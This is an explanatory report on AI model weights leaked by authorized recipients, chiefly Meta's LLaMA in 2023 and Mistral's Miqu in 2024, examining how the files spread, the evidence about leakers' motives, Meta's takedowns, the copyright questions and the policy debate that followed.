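# AI Model Weights Leaked by Enthusiastic Authorized Recipients

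## What a recipient leak is and why motive is hard to establish

A recipient leak is the unauthorized publication of an AI model's weights by a person or organization that lawfully received them from the developer. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training, and anyone who has the files can run, copy and alter the model without the developer. The two best-known cases are LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers and that became public in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral AI that appeared online as "miqu-1-70b" in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the second leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer, according to VentureBeat. His phrase implies that people leak models because they like them, without meaning any harm. That may be right, but no one has reported either leaker's own account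 of the decision.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the multipliers, and training adjusts them gradually until the scores fit the training text well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes the finished weights as holding what the model has learned.

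Most of the cost of a model goes into finding these numbers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model then cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who obtains the weights pays only the running cost. That person also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers, set before training), but RAND noted that an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights.

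A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, limit their requests, close an account, strengthen the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists these powers and points out that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The holder can remove the safety mechanisms and redistribute the result, and the developer may never find out. A takedown request can remove a file from a website, but not from the hard drives of people who already have it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that deliberately publishing weights is irreversible. Leaks are irreversible too, since a downloaded file works the same way whether or not the developer approved the download. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most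 capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on LLaMA and the Mistral model.

### Quantization and file size

RAND assumed that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, and argued that this makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer binary digits (bits), weakens this protection by shrinking the files. It also lets the model run on cheaper hardware.

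The size follows from a short calculation, in which the division by 8 converts bits to bytes:

size in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly store language models at 16 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 GB. *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 2 70B. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 35 GB and fits on an ordinary USB stick. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 47 minutes, compared with a little more than three hours for the 16-bit version. When Hugging Face wrote its guide, the largest graphics processors on the market had 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version needed at least two of them and the 4-bit version needed one.

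Actual savings are somewhat smaller than this. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization software typically divides the weights into small blocks, rounds each weight to the nearest available level and stores a scaling factor with each block. The program later uses these factors to recover approximate values. The scaling factors take up space, as do a running program's working buffers. In tests on two families of small language models, *FAIR-Calib* (2026) reports that memory use fell by a factor of about 3.1 to 3.2, against an ideal of 4. Hugging Face measured a fall from 29 GB to 9.5 GB for a 15.5-billion-parameter model. At a similar ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need around 45 GB to run.

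The rounding reduces accuracy surprisingly little. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models of 19 million to 176 billion parameters, at precisions from 3 to 8 bits, to find which combination of model size and precision was most accurate for a fixed total number of bits. Four bits was almost always best, so a user with limited memory generally does better with a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits than with a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. *QTALE* (2026), a paper on running models more efficiently, likewise describes 4-bit weights as causing no significant loss when the software calibrates them carefully. Hugging Face warns, however, that the output can differ from the original model's and often arrives more slowly.

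An employee who quantizes a model to run it on office hardware also makes a copy that is easy to carry away and nearly as useful to the public as the original. The Mistral file was a quantized copy.

### Who lawfully holds weights

Most users of a model never hold its files. They have hosted access, which means the developer, or a company working for it, keeps the weights on a server and answers requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API). In an October 2023 post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it gave the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to nobody outside the company except its technology partner, Microsoft, and offered everyone else an API.

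Microsoft in this example is an authorized recipient, a person or organization to whom the developer knowingly gave the weights, subject to terms. Hosting companies are one group of recipients. Chip makers may need the weights to tune their software before a model's launch, and academic researchers may need them to study how a model works internally. Some customers run a model on their own machines, which RAND calls on-premises deployment and treats as a separate environment to protect. Outside evaluators sometimes receive weights too, when a test requires more than sending requests to the model.

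Handing over files in any of these ways gives up the advantage of central storage. A later RAND study on protecting the know-how behind models observes that developers can centralize weights on secured servers, whereas know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Once a recipient has a copy, the security of the weights also depends on the recipient's staff, some of whom may never have read the terms.

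Terms for release methods vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes options ranging from models closed to all outsiders to models whose weights, code and data anyone may use, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places gated or researcher-only access between these extremes. Under **gated access**, people apply for the weights and the developer approves or refuses each applicant, as Meta did with LLaMA. **Early access** goes to customers or partners the developer has chosen, before or instead of a public release, and may include the weights or only hosted use. This difference is important here because a developer can switch off hosted use. In an **open-weight release**, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls "non-gated downloadable".

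Recipient leaks occur under gated access and early access, where the developer has shared the files but still wants to limit who has them. They cannot occur with an open-weight release, because the weights are already public. A user can still break the licence of an open-weight model, for example by putting it to a forbidden use, but this discloses nothing new. RAND saw no further value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

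### Three tests for a recipient leak

A disclosure counts as a recipient leak if it passes three tests:

- The discloser, or the discloser's employer, held the weights with the developer's permission.
- The discloser deliberately made the weights public, and the developer's terms did not allow it.
- Harm to the developer was not the aim.

A break-in fails the first test, even if the intruder uses a password stolen from an authorized recipient. Accidental exposure fails the second, because nobody decides to disclose anything. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes such an accident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A default setting in the company's content management system made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model.

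Espionage and sale by insiders are harder to classify. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the ways attackers could use people to get weights, and in each case the insider serves someone who wants to take something from the developer. A seller may have no grudge against the developer, but the buyer is paying for an advantage that harms it. The buyer also usually has good reason to keep the files private, whereas a recipient leak makes them public.

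The third test is the weakest because it concerns the recipient's state of mind, whereas anyone with a copy of the contract can check the first two. A definition that presumed goodwill would assume an answer to the question of why recipients leak, so it is safer to read the test as excluding cases with positive evidence of hostility, such as a grudge or a payment from a rival. A case without such evidence stays in the category, but its motive remains open because a lack of known malice does not show enthusiasm.

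RAND's framework makes little distinction between an enthusiast and a spy. It groups insiders with criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and industrial spies, and it presents all 38 of its ways to obtain the weights as strategies for an attacker. This may not matter much when a developer is guarding its own servers, since a control that stops a spy from copying files will also stop an enthusiast. It matters more when the files are on a customer's machines, where the developer has fewer technical controls and relies more on contracts, trust and deterrence. These all depend on what the person holding the files wants.

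### First disclosers and amplifiers

Two kinds of people take part in a leak. The first discloser moves the weights outside the authorized group. Amplifiers did not receive the weights from the developer, but they copy, host or improve the files after the leak. A leak needs only one first discloser. *TRAP* (2024), which proposes a way to recognize a model from its answers, observes that one person's conduct was enough to break the distribution process in the LLaMA case, though it misnames the model as Llama 2.

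Most recorded statements of motive come from people who helped spread the files after the first leak. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped distribute LLaMA, told *The Verge* that the model's release would very likely be "a huge milestone". He also posted his own transcript of the interview on GitHub, under the name shawwn. There is no comparable interview with the person who first leaked the files.

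This imbalance is expected, because an amplifier has usually signed nothing with the developer and can gain credit by speaking. A first discloser who speaks risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and may end their employer's relationship with a supplier. Amplifiers' statements help to explain why leaked weights spread so quickly, but they are poor evidence of the first discloser's motive, because the first discloser had to break an agreement and had more to lose.

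Developers' descriptions of motives have a different weakness. Mensch, not the employee, used the word "over-enthusiastic." He may well have known what happened, but a company that wants to keep its customers also has reason to describe the conduct of a customer's staff mildly.

### Enthusiasm, status and convenience

In everyday speech, "enthusiasm" can mean several different motives. Defining each one narrowly makes it possible to find that a motive was absent, which a definition covering all of them would not allow.

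| Motive | What the discloser wants | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | Other people to have and use the model | Instructions or help for downloaders; earlier messages about wanting others to try it | No interest in whether anyone uses the files |
| Status | Credit from an audience for having or sharing the model | A claim of responsibility, or hints under a lasting pseudonym | A throwaway account and no later claim, even to friends |
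| Convenience | To save time or effort on a task of the discloser's own | Files placed where the discloser needed them, with no announcement | An equally easy permitted route; extra effort spent on publicity |

Imagining slightly different circumstances can help separate the motives. If nobody could ever connect the leak with the leaker, a person who wanted only status would have no reason to leak. If the developer had offered a permitted route that was just as quick, a person who wanted only convenience would have taken it. An enthusiast might leak in both situations. A person can have more than one motive, and the table does not list every possible one. Someone with no special liking for this model may publish its weights because they believe no company should restrict a model. If they mean the leak as a protest against the developer, the third test is in doubt.

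The leaker's own words are the most direct evidence of motive, and they are most useful when they date from before the leak. Afterwards, a hostile leaker has as much reason as a friendly one to claim good intentions. A court record can be better evidence because it may contain private messages, computer logs and testimony under oath. But defendants also have an incentive to claim a harmless motive, and many disputes settle before any of this material becomes public.

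The remaining evidence is behaviour, which helps identify a motive only if that motive makes the behaviour more likely than other motives do. Anonymous posting on a public forum is weak evidence of motive, because an enthusiast afraid of dismissal would do it, and so would someone seeking status among a few friends who knew who was behind the account.

An incident in April 2026 illustrates the problem, although it involved hosted access, not weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Gizmodo, an anonymous member told Bloomberg that the group was "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with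 them". Bloomberg saw a live demonstration and screenshots, which support the claim of access but not the stated motive. The group's conduct is slightly better evidence of motive. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and no cyberattacks. This is consistent with curiosity, but also with caution, because harmless requests are less likely to attract the developer's attention. Even if the members were curious, they may not have been enthusiasts in the narrower sense, since they appear to have kept the model within their group, which suggests that they wanted to use Mythos themselves more than they wanted others to have it.

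## How Meta's LLaMA weights spread from researcher access in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download its weights. Unusually good records of the leak survive, including Meta's instructions to applicants, its later copyright notice and a long first-person account by someone who helped spread the leak. They show that the leaked files came from a download link Meta had issued, but not who made the files public or why.

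### Case-by-case approval

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta justified the release by arguing that few researchers had the computing power to study large language models, which was slowing work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. Smaller models, it said, would let more people take part. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at about a tenth of the size and could run on a single graphics processor. This also made the files attractive to hobbyists, who could hope to run such a model themselves.

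Meta licensed the weights for non-commercial research and said it would decide case by case on applications from academic researchers and people affiliated with governments, civil society organizations and industry laboratories. In the same announcement, Meta described "publicly releasing" LLaMA as part of its commitment to open science, which sent a mixed message about who should have the model.

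The setup page of the *LLaMA* code repository describes how applicants got the weights. They filled in a Google form, and Meta e-mailed approved applicants a signed URL, which is a web address containing a code that authorizes the download. They then pasted this address into a short program called download.sh and ran it. Later events showed that the address worked for anyone who had it.

It is unclear how closely Meta checked applicants. The Decoder wrote that numerous Reddit comments described Meta giving access without much questioning. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but one named person's account is consistent with them. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used the message board 4chan, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Ortega said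 he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta had approved at least one user of the forum where the leak appeared.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta in June how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. A month later, the writers Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) sued Meta for training LLaMA on their books, and their *Complaint* alleged that Meta had disclosed neither its criteria nor its recipients. Without knowing how many people Meta approved, nobody outside the company can work out how rare the leaker's behaviour was. One leaker among a hundred recipients would suggest a much higher risk per recipient than one among ten thousand.

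### The torrent and the pull request

A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan on 2 or 3 March, in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-playing. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dated the post to Thursday 2 March, at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time, whereas CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dated it to Friday 3 March.

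A torrent identifies a set of files on the BitTorrent network. Everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to others, so a developer has no central server to shut down. Shawn Presser, who amplified the leak, published a byte count a few days later that put this set at 235 GB. The four LLaMA models have about 118 billion parameters in total, which would take up 236 GB at 16 bits each. Analytics India Magazine mentioned only the smallest and largest models, but the byte count fits all four without quantization.

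Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project there by opening a pull request, which the project's owners may accept or ignore. This one was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at Meta's application process, because the torrent link appeared alongside the link to the application form. Another pull request linked to an alternative set of weights. Nothing connects the people who opened these pull requests with the original post.

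### The download link inside the torrent

The best evidence of the leak's origin is a script that Presser found among the torrent's files while the rest were still downloading. It contained a working download link. In notes posted on GitHub as shawwn, he concluded that the leaker had accidentally included the personal link Meta had sent them.

Meta's setup instructions suggest how this could happen. An approved applicant who followed them would have the weights on their computer, along with an edited copy of download.sh that still contained the signed URL. Whoever made the torrent could easily have included the script with the weights. Presser thought the leaker was an outside applicant and not a Meta employee, because Meta was sending such links to the people it approved. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, also thought an early recipient was the most likely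 source, but based this only on the restrictions on who could have the model.

The link shows that Meta had approved somebody and that this person's link was distributed with the files, but not that the same person made the torrent. The recipient might have shared a folder with a colleague, or an intruder might have copied it from the recipient's computer, in which case this was not a recipient leak. The applicant might have used a false name, and "llamanon" might have reposted someone else's torrent. A leak by the approved recipient is still the most likely explanation because it involves the fewest additional steps, but this is an inference.

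If the leaker left the link in by mistake, they may have been in a hurry or unworried about the consequences, since a person who feared discovery would probably have checked the folder before publishing it. Both explanations are compatible with enthusiasm, but someone who had applied under a false name would also have had little to fear. The pseudonym "llamanon" and the choice of forum are ambiguous too. Members of a chatbot thread were likely to use the model, which would appeal to an enthusiast, but they were also likely to applaud the leaker. Analytics India Magazine reported that 4chan users welcomed the leak.

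Meta could probably have identified the recipient. Presser expected the company to have a list of the links it had sent out, which it could search for the matching one. Analytics India Magazine described the identifier as a device for tracking down leakers, but it cited no evidence, and signed URLs are ordinarily used to control who can download a file. The leaker could have removed the link by deleting one script, which would not have removed a fingerprint in the weights themselves.

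Meta did not publicly name anyone in its response to the leak, and no report from the time mentions a lawsuit or other sanction against the recipient, though Meta may have acted privately. A spokesperson told Vice, in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could refer to the leaker, the downloaders or both. Kadrey and colleagues noted that Meta had not disclosed what part it played in the leak, "if any", but they offered no evidence that it had played one.

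### Shawn Presser's account

Presser's account is the fullest by anyone who helped spread the files. In the interview transcript he posted as shawwn (2023), he said he had heard about LLaMA and wanted to try it. The torrent he started was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the link. He used it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with the model within about 30 minutes. He then announced the link publicly.

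Meta disabled the download source within two hours. At about 2 a.m., Presser realized that he could replace it. Distributing such large files is usually expensive because hosting companies charge for each gigabyte that users download, but Presser knew of a Cloudflare storage service without that charge. Ninety minutes later, he had copied the weights there and changed his download script, llama-dl, to fetch them from Cloudflare. His Twitter announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time he was interviewed.

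His figures are not entirely consistent. In the GitHub notes, he put the torrent's speed at 11 megabytes per second, at which the complete set would take about 6 hours. Torrent speeds change with the number of people sharing, so both estimates may have been right when he made them, and by either one the link saved him hours.

Presser wrote in the notes that he was "impatient and curious" and did not want to wait until the next day, so convenience explains well what he did to get the weights. It does not explain why he then announced the link and built a mirror. Announcing the link did not speed up his own work, and he expected Meta to close it as soon as the company noticed. The mirror took him another 90 minutes to build that night.

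Presser's enthusiasm also showed in his efforts to make LLaMA useful to other people. Early users had complained that its output was poor, and Presser traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's code, which made the choice of words too random and did not discourage repetition. After he changed the settings, he thought the output was close to GPT-3's, and he pointed other users to the improved version. He wanted individual programmers to have the same tools as professional researchers. He also imagined language models booking medical appointments and teaching children, and he expected the benefits to exceed the harm by at least ten to one.

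There is also evidence of status-seeking, but it is harder to separate from this. Presser acted under his own name and staked his "personal reputation" on the safety of the download script. He told *The Verge* that he assumed thousands of people had been able to download LLaMA, "which was very gratifying". The gratification could come from having helped them or from being known for it. When the reporter asked about his other work, he listed projects he was proud of and said he liked doing things that spread on Twitter and affect people. He does not seem to have distinguished between the two rewards.

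Neither motive quite fits his description of the mirror. He said that he "didn't have to accept defeat" and that the idea of pulling it off was too enticing to resist. He seems to have treated the blocked link as a technical challenge, which a person might enjoy without caring much about the model or the audience.

Presser's reasoning depended partly on his not being the first to disclose the weights. In the shawwn notes, he argued that his opinion of the risks hardly mattered because LLaMA was already openly available through the torrent, an argument the person who started the torrent could not have made. Presser had also created Books3, a large collection of books that, according to Kadrey and colleagues, Meta's own paper lists as part of LLaMA's training data.

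### Cheaper hardware, fine-tunes and weight differences

Other people soon made the files easier to use. A Hacker News user described quantizing the 65-billion-parameter model to 8 bits and running it on one rented graphics processor for $1.50 an hour, in a comment that Presser copied into his notes. Analytics India Magazine reported that researchers had got LLaMA working on a single consumer graphics card, and that one of them had run the smallest version on an ordinary processor at several words per second. On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which reimplemented the software for running LLaMA so that it didn't need a powerful graphics processor. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro.

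Such tools cannot distinguish a leaked file from one that Meta supplied. Their developers could support LLaMA without distributing it, and some were careful to do so. Justine (2023), who contributed faster file loading to llama.cpp, hoped to make language models more accessible to the public, but told new users to request the weights from Meta.

Fine-tuning created a harder problem. To fine-tune a model, a developer continues its training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the existing weights. Stanford University researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to produce Alpaca, a version that follows instructions. Publishing the new model would have meant publishing a slightly altered LLaMA. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the Stanford team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

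Some developers published weight differences instead. For every weight, they subtracted the original value from the fine-tuned one:

difference = fine-tuned weight − original LLaMA weight

The published file contained the difference between each fine-tuned weight and Meta's original, so a weight that training had moved from 0.50 to 0.53 appeared as 0.03. A user who already had LLaMA could add these differences to the original weights to get the fine-tuned model. The file had no practical use without LLaMA. Publishing only the differences let developers share their own work without redistributing Meta's, but it did little to restrict access because the original weights were available by torrent.

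Users also prepared for Meta to remove files. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a Hugging Face discussion about the LLaMA fine-tune Vicuna, edmundronald asked for a copy on BitTorrent. One user replied that a torrent existed but that they could not legally link to it. When another user asked why anyone would want one, a reply suggested that it would protect the files from a copyright notice by Meta. In this case, at least, the prospect of a takedown encouraged people to use a channel that Meta could not easily control.

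### Meta's takedown notices and the copyright question

Within days of the leak, Meta first asked Hugging Face to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero told one uploader that Meta considered the upload an unauthorized distribution, and invited both sides to comment publicly "for accountability and transparency". Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also cautioned users against uploading the weights.

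On 20 March, a company acting for Meta wrote to GitHub about llama-dl, a script that downloaded the LLaMA weights from elsewhere. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) claimed that LLaMA was Meta's property and that nobody could distribute it without written permission. The sender also believed that all or most of other users' copies of the project infringed Meta's rights to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. This removed a convenient way to find the weights, but the torrent did not depend on llama-dl.

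Meta's notice relied on copyright rather than the licence. Presser had never agreed to the licence, so Meta could not simply accuse him of breaking its terms. Copyright applies without an agreement, which made it the more natural basis for action against people who spread the weights further, provided that copyright covers weights.

Copyright may not protect LLaMA's weights. US copyright law protects original expression by human authors and excludes facts, ideas and methods of operation. People write the training code and choose the data, but an automated process calculates the weights. Critics of Meta's position can argue that the weights record statistical facts about text, or that they are a functional part of a machine. Meta could reply that its staff made many creative choices in designing the model and selecting its data. GitHub's response does not settle the question, because the Digital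 Millennium Copyright Act protects a host from liability if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The host therefore has good reason to comply without judging the claim.

Before Meta's notice arrived, Presser conceded in the shawwn notes that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal. He thought Meta was unlikely to pursue people over it, because attacking researchers for using something it advertised as open source would damage its reputation among them. But he warned that anyone who charged for access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. Meta tolerated less than he expected, though its notice targeted a download tool, not people who merely ran the model.

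Kadrey and colleagues challenged Meta's claim to sole copyright in LLaMA by arguing that the model was an infringing derivative of the books used to train it. The judge dismissed that theory in November 2023, but his ruling left open whether Meta or anyone else can own copyright in weights.

### The dispute over harm and benefit

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of "personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea", according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about models with unknown capabilities. In a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop, he argued that distributing each such model widely adds to the chance that someone will discover a truly dangerous one.

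Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, objected to CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA relatively closed to the general public but accessible to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* makes almost the same observation, predicting that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules, as the Stanford team had done. Unlike most critics of the release, however, it favours making such models widely available. The observation counts mainly against restrictions that only honest people respect, so it can support either stronger control or none.

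In a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley blamed Meta more than the leaker. They described the leak as regrettable but predictable and criticized the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They accepted that open models can help outsiders find weaknesses and can limit the power of a few large companies, but complained that Meta appeared not to have assessed what would happen if the weights spread beyond approved researchers. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers hosted access or a restricted environment on its own computers, and what it had changed since.

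The senators' letter makes a stronger case that the leak was foreseeable than that it was harmful. Meta had sent complete copies to an undisclosed number of people, any one of whom could leak the model by breaking the terms. As evidence of danger, the senators noted that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, whereas ChatGPT refused. But LLaMA was a base model, without the additional training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests, so the difference reflects the type of model as much as Meta's care. The senators also mentioned people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and Stanford's withdrawal of its Alpaca demonstration after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The Alpaca case involved university researchers, the kind of user Meta had meant to serve.

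A Meta spokesperson defended the company's approach to Vice, saying that LLaMA was meant to help researchers evaluate and improve such models and that the release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported that Meta would continue its open research practices despite the leak. These statements defend gated access as a policy but do not explain how Meta intended to prevent another recipient from leaking weights.

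Some supporters of openness told The Verge that wider access would improve AI safety, and Guzman described their hope that it would push developers to establish safeguards. The rapid work on hardware and fine-tuning also let many more people study a capable model. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the leak. Alpaca came from an institution whose researchers were eligible to apply for access, and outsiders could already download other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B. Hobbyists without an affiliation probably gained the most, since Meta's stated criteria excluded them.

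### Documented misuse and the change in Meta's policy

The clearest documented misuse was hateful content. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism and technology, found that 4chan users had altered the leaked model, and screenshots suggested that some versions could express deeply antisemitic ideas. Customized models and conversation logs continued to circulate there after Meta asked for the download link to be removed. GNET also found that some users had built their chatbots with publicly available tools instead of LLaMA. Ortega's chatbot used LLaMA, but he would not have needed the leak if he really had Meta's permission to download the model.

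These cases fall well short of the wave of fraud that Ladish expected. Presser had argued that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. The public record from 2023 is consistent with his view, but it would look the same if misuse was common and hard to trace. A phishing message doesn't show which model wrote it, so investigators may have had no way to connect a campaign with LLaMA.

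Meta then moved away from selective access, which had failed. On 18 July 2023, it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, although users still had to request the files. In the Llama 2 instructions, which Presser copied to GitHub, Meta warned that download links would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. People who requested the models through Hugging Face could expect access within one or two days. Expiring links would have blocked Presser's shortcut if he had found the script a day late, but they would not have stopped the torrent, because the leaker had already downloaded the weights.

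It is unclear whether the leak caused this change. The leak had shown that selective approval could not keep the weights within a chosen group, and it had attracted a large community of developers to Meta's model. But Meta had described openness as its aim from the beginning, and may have intended to widen access anyway. It did not follow the senators' suggestion of keeping the weights on its own computers. The new policy gave recipients much less reason to leak a model after its launch, though copies could still leak beforehand, as happened with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

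## How a Mistral customer's copy became public as Miqu in 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev uploaded a language model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that a customer's employee had leaked it. He also said the model was derived from Meta's Llama 2, which researchers have since confirmed by comparing the two models' weights. Mensch is the only source for the claim about the leaker.

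### The upload and the search for an origin

According to the file history of *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev first uploaded a 2-bit version of 25.5 GB, then a 4-bit version of 41.4 GB, and later a 5-bit version of 48.8 GB. The model has about 69 billion parameters, so these files use roughly 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. These figures are higher than the nominal ones because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps parts of the model at higher precision.

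The model card, the text that introduces a model on Hugging Face, was only 491 bytes long. In it, miqudev called Miqu the "First model in the potential series" and gave the prompt format, which was Mistral's. The card also warned users not to change the settings that govern how the model tracks word positions, and listed the only sampling settings the uploader had tried. It did not name a developer, give a licence or explain the upload.

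Someone posted a link on 4chan the same day, and VentureBeat thought the poster might also have been miqudev. The LLaMA torrent had appeared there ten months earlier.

Users then tried to work out what Miqu was. AI News, a newsletter that summarizes chat-server discussions, reported three theories on 30 January in *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024). Miqu might be a leaked copy of Mistral Medium, a distillation of it (a different model trained on its answers), or a fine-tuned Llama 2. The newsletter considered the matter "not proven either way". Mistral Medium was the company's best model at the time, and its weights were not public. According to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*, customers could use it only through Mistral's API, which had a waiting list.

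Some clues to Miqu's origin were stronger than others. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Others connected it with Miku, an anime character. Miqu also used Mistral's prompt format, but anyone could have copied that. A stronger clue came from the X user Teortaxes, who observed on 30 January that Miqu phrased its answers exactly as Mistral Medium did, even in Russian (Dataconomy, 2024).

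Another user posted the model's structure in Hugging Face's *Discussion Thread*. It had 80 layers and represented each fragment of text with 8,192 numbers, the same as Llama 2 70B, and it worked with Llama 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into fragments. This made a connection with Llama 2 likely but did not show who had done the additional training. The matching phrases did not show this either. An outsider who fine-tuned Llama 2 on Mistral Medium's answers would have produced a model with the same structure and much the same phrasing, so users without inside knowledge could not distinguish a leak from a good imitation.

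### Mensch's statement, claim by claim

In a post on 31 January, Mensch wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. He said Mistral had retrained this model from Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few chosen customers. TechBriefly (2024) reproduces part of the post, and VentureBeat reproduces almost all of it.

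Nobody outside Mistral has confirmed that the leaker worked for a customer. One commenter on Hugging Face wrote that Mistral had shared a quantized version with some partners, but did not say how they knew and may have been paraphrasing Mensch. The claim is plausible because businesses with confidential data often prefer to run a model on their own machines rather than send the data to a supplier, which requires having the model's files. Mistral still served such customers later. Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that the weights of Mistral Medium 3 were closed but that customers could host the model themselves on four or more graphics processors.

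The files support the claim that the copy was quantized. The repository never included a higher-precision version, and one commenter concluded that miqudev probably didn't have one. If the customer had received only the 5-bit file, miqudev must have made the smaller files from it, as another commenter suggested.

The watermark is harder to assess because Mensch did not describe it and Mistral has published no way to check for one. A mark shared by every copy would prove only that the model was Mistral's. To trace a leak from the files to a particular customer, Mistral would need a different fingerprint in each customer's copy. Mensch knew, or believed, that the source was a customer, perhaps because Mistral had read a fingerprint in the files or because the customer had confessed. Mentioning a watermark in public warned other customers that Mistral might trace their copies, whether or not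 the mark had helped in this case.

Mensch said the model finished pretraining on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, which would make Miqu about four months old when it leaked. No outsider has checked this date. He did not say that Miqu was Mistral Medium, although many people understood him that way. AI News' *Model* page, for example, has the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint".

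Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" is the oddest part of his statement, because it does not fit easily with the "few selected customers" in the next sentence. He may have meant that Mistral handed out the files with few formalities, and if so, more people had copies than "early access" suggests. The remark also bears on whether the employee broke any terms. Mensch's use of the word "leaked" implies that the customer had no permission to publish, but Mistral has not released the contract, so nobody outside the two companies can say how clearly it forbade this or whether the employee had ever seen it.

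Mistral had commercial reasons to describe events as Mensch did. Calling the leaker over-enthusiastic spared the customer embarrassment. Calling the model old reassured buyers that Mistral's paid service was still better than the free files, and Mensch ended the post by promising that more was on the way. His admission about Llama 2 is more credible because it helped the company less, as Mistral was known for training its own models. But the admission did him little harm, because users had already found the Llama structure.

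### Comparing the weights with Llama 2

A year later, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested this admission in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They developed a way to tell from the weights alone whether two models began training from separate sets of random numbers.

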